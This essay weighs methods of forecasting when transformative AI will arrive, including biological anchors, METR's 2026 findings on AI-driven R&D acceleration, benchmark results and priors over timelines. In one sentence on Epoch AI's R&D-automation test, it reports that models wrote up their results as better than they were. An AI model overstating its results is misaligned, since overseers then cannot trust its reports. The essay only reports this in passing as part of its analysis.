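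Yudkowsky's more fundamental objection is that nobody can plot how much computing AI will require over time. In his view, that requirement falls as people learn more about building minds, while the available computing rises, and AI arrives when the two meet. Forecasters therefore cannot date its arrival from the available computing alone.

Yudkowsky also argues that the missing threshold can't be derived from biology. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI was due once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. AI uses energy so differently from a brain that the comparison is useless, and he expects the same to be true of computation.

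Cotra's forecast does lower the computing requirement every year to account for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky answers that researchers also replace old methods with new ones, and that an old method might never have worked with any amount of computing. He estimates that Cotra's rate implies AI became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the methods of 2006 should have matched anything from 2021 if given 50 times as much computing. He thinks this is plainly false. In 2006 researchers could not train networks more than a few layers deep, and had no standard way to turn extra computing into better results. The team that won a 2007 round of a contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, whereas a team today might train one large model.

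More recent measurements partly support him. Epoch AI's newsletter describes *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this figure is doubtful because the extension covers five orders of magnitude. If the advantage does grow with scale, no single multiplier converts the computation needed with new methods into the computation needed with old ones. "The computation needed with the methods of 2020" may then not be a definite number, although Davidson's model explicitly assumes that it is.

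Alexander thinks the evidence so far counts against Yudkowsky, because AI has kept improving smoothly with more computing and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. He considers the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, a real change but too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

They may or may not amount to a new paradigm, depending on the definition, but Yudkowsky had also given a more precise criterion: even a small change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it made the computing needed for a given result halve faster than every two years. Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 3.0 a year means the requirement has been halving about every eight months. By that standard Yudkowsky was right, although the improvement came without the break in methods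 that he thought likely. Cotra's model can accommodate the faster rate if one number is changed, but she did not have that number in 2020.

Yudkowsky also suspected that the date had been settled before the calculation. The science fiction writer Charles Platt once joked that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away ("Platt's law"), and Cotra's median was thirty-odd years. Yudkowsky remarked that an adjustable input such as algorithmic progress makes it easy to land on such a date. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky disputes that past forecasts fit Platt's law closely, and says that people who read the same report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to 40 years. The corrected model now gives a wait of a few years, so the method does not always produce thirty. Cotra also had few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. Besides the one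 she used, she knew of only one, which mostly predated deep learning.

Karnofsky defends Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 as impressive, given that most people thought it was nowhere near. If transformative AI comes in 2030, Moravec's predicted wait of 22 years was about half the actual wait, and Cotra's of 32 years was about three times the actual wait. On that assumption, Cotra's more careful estimate of the computing needed did not make the forecast more accurate.

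### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms but thinks they miss the purpose of the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that the model "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error and that computing is the only major obstacle. He believes neither, because he thinks developers also need training data, suitable practice tasks and people to run the experiments, and will probably find cheaper methods.

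A latest date for transformative AI still holds if developers find a cheaper method. If they can afford an expensive route by 2060, and that route works, then transformative AI should come by 2060 by that route or a cheaper one. In a readiness argument, a sufficient set of conditions gives a latest date, while an enabling condition gives only an earliest one. Karnofsky uses the threshold to set a latest date, so he needs it to be sufficient.

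Yudkowsky suspected that the methods of 2020, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has tested this, because developers changed their methods as they scaled up. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's representative points out an inconsistency in his position, since he says both that Cotra's estimate is predictably too high and that it isn't even an upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that". He replies that we can learn very little from the biological estimate about when transformative AI will arrive, and that he thinks Cotra's date is too late for other reasons.

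Karnofsky replies that he doesn't expect the exact methods of 2020 to be enough either. He expects something fairly close to them to work once people have had abundant computing and several decades to improve the methods. This is plausible, but the condition now includes decades of further invention as well as computing, and nobody has measured how much invention is needed.

Cotra's evolution anchor, which looks like the safest bound because evolution did produce human intelligence, may still be too low. It counts the operations inside brains, but rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. Cotra thought this would probably take less computation than simulating the brains, but she was not sure.

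Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent or more by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. Its arrival in 2030 or in 2090 would be compatible with all of these estimates. He also had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 per cent, which could embarrass him because many forecasters now do.

A mistaken growth rate also affects the model when it is treated as a bound. Karnofsky chose 2060 partly because developers would by then be "swimming in compute" after forty years of growth. If compute grew by a constant factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, developers would reach the same level in 22 years instead of forty, which would move the date from 2060 to about 2042.

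### Averaging the anchors

Alexander also defends the threshold by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. He says a forecaster who keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gets nearly the same date. If he is right, including the worms barely affects the forecast.

But they don't help either. Suppose a forecaster multiplies five guesses, each too high or too low by a factor of two. The errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Averaging several such estimates improves the result further, provided each is a rough measurement of the same quantity. Including an unrelated number does not help, and the amount of computation done by the nervous systems of ancient nematodes may be such a number. A very high anchor and a very low one happened to balance, but this is no evidence for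 the anchors in between. The case for the model then rests on the horizon of hours to days, and Alexander says it is hard to tell whether the average worked as intended or was lucky.

### Crossing a threshold

Cotra's model specifies its condition more independently of the outcome than most of the historical arguments do. People can count the operations in a training run without knowing how the trained model will affect the economy. Converting those operations to effective compute is harder, as Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 shows, but people can debate the conversion before the outcome is known.

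Evidence could also show the model to be wrong, and for the one-second anchor it probably has. GPT-3 used 10²³ operations in 2020, and six years of growth at 10.7 times a year would bring that to about 10²⁹, the one-second threshold in the table above. According to Alexander, by February 2026 AI could do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours. Yet nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened, so he considers the one-second anchor ruled out.

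A defender can move on to the one-day threshold and then the one-year threshold, which effective compute would reach in about 2031 and 2033 at the same rate. This is less evasive than adding a new condition after each failure, because Cotra listed the longer horizons in advance. But the dates are less secure. *Takeoff speeds update* assumes that growth in computation slows gradually from 2025, because keeping up the old pace beyond about 2030 would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

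Cotra wrote that she was estimating when developers could afford the computation, not when transformative AI would exist, and her model includes no lag between the two. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when data or testing might hold developers back, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when they would probably have found another way. She treated the result as a rough central estimate, in effect assuming that the two errors cancel and the average lag is about zero. Waits of decades were common among the inventions in Potter's data, though few of those inventions had as many people and as much money behind them as AI does.

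Cotra's 10 per cent reserve covers the possibility that every threshold is too low, but not that no amount of computing is enough by itself. Computing has so far reached two thresholds, Moravec's in the 2000s and the one-second threshold in about 2026, and neither was enough for transformative AI.

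## What should count as evidence that transformative AI is near?

When computing power passes a proposed threshold and transformative AI does not arrive, people who expect it soon can reply that some other piece was not yet in place, and people who expect it late can reply that developers still haven't found the missing ingredient. Neither reply is informative by itself, because both are compatible with an arrival in 2027 or in 2127. Whenever transformative AI does arrive, both groups can conclude that whatever was missing has been found.

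Both forms appear in a discussion among readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. One reader argues that AI has advanced from chatbots to agents that carry out whole tasks, and that sceptics must explain why it should stop there. That reader shifts the burden of proof to the sceptics but doesn't name anything that has to happen next. Another thinks language models can't depart from established patterns, as good jokes and stories must. A third counters with an example in which a model immediately inferred that an invented doctrine about souls would set a novel's heroine against her parents. These last two can't settle their disagreement because nobody said beforehand what would count as departing from a pattern.

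A more promising candidate in the same discussion is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Developers currently fix a model's parameters before they release it. One reader considers this the main obstacle to the largest effects on science and the economy. Another points out that an agent that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of five to ten, which no employer would accept. Together, these remarks suggest a condition that anyone could check, which is that an AI learns a new office task from ten demonstrations and can still do it a month later. Events could then disprove either a sceptic's claim that transformative AI cannot come before that point or an enthusiast's claim that it will come within five years after it.

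### Ten years without success

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the conditions for transformative AI have been in place for ten years. If they have, it arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10 per cent chance each year. By the waiting-time formula, there is then a 37 per cent chance that it would still be missing today. If the conditions were not in place, it would certainly be missing. So, given that it has not arrived:

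> chance that the conditions were in place = (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 27%

Ten years without success have cut the forecaster's confidence in readiness nearly in half but have not ruled it out. The size of the drop depends on the success rate.

| Arrival rate if the conditions were in place | Chance of ten years without success | Chance that the conditions were in place (previously 50%) |
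|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 82% | 45% |
| 0.1 a year | 37% | 27% |
| 0.5 a year | 0.7% | 0.7% |

At the lowest rate, the one implied by Potter's 64 per cent figure, "somebody would have done it by now" is a very poor argument. It is a good one if the rate is high, as it may be for AI because so many people are trying to build it. But even then it shows only that the conditions were missing for most of the ten years, and they may have been met last month.

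Encouraging evidence works in the same way. If "near" means, say, within five years, then:

> odds that AI is near, after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AI is near / chance of the evidence if it is not)

A result that one would expect in either case has a ratio of about 1 and should change nobody's mind, however impressive it is.

### Twice as fast towards an unknown distance

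METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it moved many people towards earlier dates. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate from an index of benchmarks, or standard tests, is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

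Faster progress would bring transformative AI sooner, but METR did not measure how much more progress is needed. If ten years of progress at the old pace remained, it would take five years at twice that pace, nearly eight at 1.3 times and a little over three at 3 times. If thirty years remained, it would take until the 2040s even at twice the old pace.

The cause of the acceleration may matter more than its size. Hiring more researchers might double the pace once, but if AI is causing the acceleration, better AI could raise the pace again. People call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, the "RSI" of Mowshowitz's title. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR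 saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for a forecast.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That is much higher than METR's estimate, and METR considers these answers very weak evidence. But the two figures could be consistent. If AI made people 12 times faster at a little over half of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

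The pace had also nearly doubled once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. No runaway improvement followed in the next eighteen months. So we should expect such a jump now and then even if transformative AI is not near, though we can't tell from one precedent how often. The jump also doesn't appear on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures and none on a fourth. METR itself warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace it uses for comparison may have been unusually slow.

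Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" such a doubling. On 9 November 2026, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models.

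A safety rule can sensibly count expectations, because benchmark scores come out after the research behind them and Anthropic admits that it has previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards. But an expectation is a forecast, so citing it as evidence for another forecast means relying on Anthropic's forecasters. The filing does not say which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR could at least examine the data from earlier in the year. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved lean towards thinking it had not.

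Statements from AI companies are more useful when they include a date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". That statement has no deadline, so there is no particular year when we could say it was wrong. OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, so it will be clear then whether the company has met its goal.

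### Checkable tasks and real work

OpenAI also measures how often its agents finish actual research assignments without help. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives these figures for 2026:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of the task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. If another doubling lowered it by the same amount, agents would have finished about 24 per cent of the eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks, roughly their success rate in March on tasks a quarter as long. That would be a fourfold increase in task length in seven months, or a doubling every three and a half months. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* reported the same pace for recent models on METR's coding tasks.

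Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, and finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmarks predict. Both calculations can be right. An employer who has to check all of an agent's work may care more about Naam's, because an agent that fails half the time still needs a supervisor. But anyone who wants to use such data to forecast a date should choose the success rate before looking at the trend.

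Most of these measurements also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer results of 20 November, which include work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on is the main limit on research, the length of coding task an agent can complete may keep doubling for some time without bringing transformative AI much closer.

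### Tests with a pass mark

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. A sceptic could reasonably have said then that AI could not make sense of an unfamiliar situation, and that transformative AI would have to wait until it could. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

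AI had met the sceptic's condition within eight months, at least on the adapted setup. Anyone who expected this to take decades was wrong, but the result doesn't show whether transformative AI is near, because the ability to solve these environments was at most one of several enabling conditions. Similarly, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Developers now master new benchmarks so quickly that they would probably have solved ARC-AGI-3 within a year or two whether transformative AI was five years away or thirty. If so, the ratio in the odds formula is not far above 1.

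In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test more relevant to recursive self-improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. This fits METR's finding, because the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting researchers, which does not require AI to invent new methods itself.

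Epoch AI's test has a clear pass mark, and researchers can repeat it every few months, but each new generation of models has to be tested on a method that people developed after its training data ends. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show how much they could have invented without it. One method is also a small sample, since a model might fail on it and succeed on the next.

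Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The 1911 cutoff avoids the problem of fresh material. Examiners already know the right answer, so they could judge the result without waiting to see how AI affects the economy.

Passing would be strong evidence of scientific originality, although the system would have a head start, because in 1907 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Failing would be less informative, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to derive general relativity, and an economy can change enormously through work that requires far less originality. A system might also fail because it had too little training text, since a 1911 cutoff would leave even less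 than Talkie's 1930 cutoff. The examiners would also have to ask their question without giving away the idea, as they would if they asked a 1930 model about wheeled suitcases.

### Forecasting without naming conditions

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) without considering any conditions for it. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has since learned only how much effort has gone into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI.

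Let *f* be the chance that the isolated person would have given to success in the first year. After *n* years of failure:

> chance of success in the next year = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

> chance of success within the next *m* years = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

Davidson chose *f* by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, and settled on about 1 in 300. By the end of 2026, seventy years of failure had lowered the chance of AGI in the next year to 1 in 370. The table shows how *f* affects the chance of AGI by 2036.

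| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, as judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as judged at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson also counted attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computing instead of by calendar time. Both have grown quickly, so a large share of past attempts are recent and many more will follow in the coming years, which raises the forecast. Combining the versions, he put the probability at about 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100.

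This kind of forecast doesn't depend on any conditions, so nobody can rescue it by adding one or block it by pointing to a missing ingredient. It gives a definite probability that falls at a definite rate as years pass without success. But it ignores nearly everything that people argue about. The person in isolation has never heard of GPT-3 or ARC-AGI-3, and counts 2026 as another year without success, like 1966. The chances in the table fall between 2020 and 2026, while most people who were watching AI raised their estimates. Davidson meant the method as a starting point to which forecasters would add other evidence, so it cannot replace an argument about conditions.

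At the other extreme, Shane Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent on 25 November 2026, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. With about thirteen months left, 65 per cent implies an arrival rate of about 0.95 a year, more than three hundred times the chance that Davidson's calendar version gives for the next year. Part of the gap arises because Legg's standard is lower than Davidson's, and far lower than transformative AI. By minimal AGI, he means roughly an agent that can do the cognitive things that people typically can. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, was reported in October to expect it within two to three years.

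The rest of the gap must come from evidence, and Legg did not list it alongside his number. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he traced his forecast back to about 2001, when he had concluded that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially, and that 2028 had about an even chance. His readiness argument had two measurable conditions but no threshold for either.

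Giving AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 is a stronger claim in 2026 than it was in 2001, because less time remains. If Legg had spread that 50 per cent evenly over the years from 2001 to the end of 2027, and AGI had not arrived by November 2026, the chance of its arriving in the remaining months would be only about 4 per cent. To be at 65 per cent now, he must either have expected AGI very late in the period all along or have since seen a great deal of evidence for it. He may well have seen such evidence, since he works at a company with strong unreleased models. Outsiders can treat his estimate as testimony from someone who is well informed but also has a stake in the subject. The estimate meets the test of a stated date better than most, though if 2028 begins without minimal AGI, that alone will not show that 65 per cent was unreasonable, because the estimate allowed a 35 per cent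 chance of that outcome.

### A capable machine and a changed society

Even if Legg is right, AI that can do what people typically can is not yet transformative AI, because the definition requires society to change. Crawford argues on Roots of Progress (2024) that such changes are slow. Someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 could have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam engines widely, and ships and trains took about a century. Railways even increased the number of horses for a while, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station.

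Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large motor gained little. To gain more, owners had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the building around the flow of work. Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades, based on such cases and on the spread of farming, which took thousands of years, and of industry, which took centuries.

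One weakness of the argument is that most of Crawford's reasons for the delay of steam concern the engine rather than society. Newcomen's engine could pump but not turn a wheel smoothly, it burned too much coal, and it was far too heavy for a vehicle. These were limits on capability, so if Newcomen's engine corresponds to the AI of 2020, some of the wait he describes is already over. In 2024 he wrote that AI had little memory and little ability to plan, and two years later OpenAI's agents were finishing a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The electric motor is the better comparison for a machine that already works well, and its delay was still half a century.

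Enthusiasts can reply that AI differs from a motor because it could plan the new factory layout itself, or take over a person's job without any new layout. One reader of Crawford's essay doubts that AI can be dropped into a job this way. Everyone wants AI they can just plug in, the reader says, but it almost never works like that, because training, career paths and eventually whole industries have to change around it. Another reader notes that good medical practice takes at least a decade to spread through a country's health system, even when the evidence is clear and money is no obstacle. Smarter software may not shorten that delay.

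Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. This is good evidence that customers are not taking fifty years to start buying AI. But revenue measures what customers pay rather than how much they benefit, and a factory owner in 1890 could also have bought an electric motor long before benefiting much from it.

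The transition might even begin before AI passes the tests of general ability. One Astral Codex Ten reader says that if AI can replace most office workers, it hardly matters that it can't write a convincing sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*. In that case, a forecaster who waits for AGI will be late. If Crawford is right, though, the transition will come after AGI. Two people who both accept Legg's date of 2028 for AGI could therefore still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, and benchmark scores would not resolve their disagreement.

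A measure of the transition itself, such as economic growth, could settle the question. Crawford thinks sustained growth of 10 per cent a year or more is possible in an age of AI. At 10 per cent, an economy doubles in about seven years. Statisticians can check for such growth without deciding whether any machine is intelligent. But they would need several years of figures to know that it was sustained, and by then the transition would be well under way.
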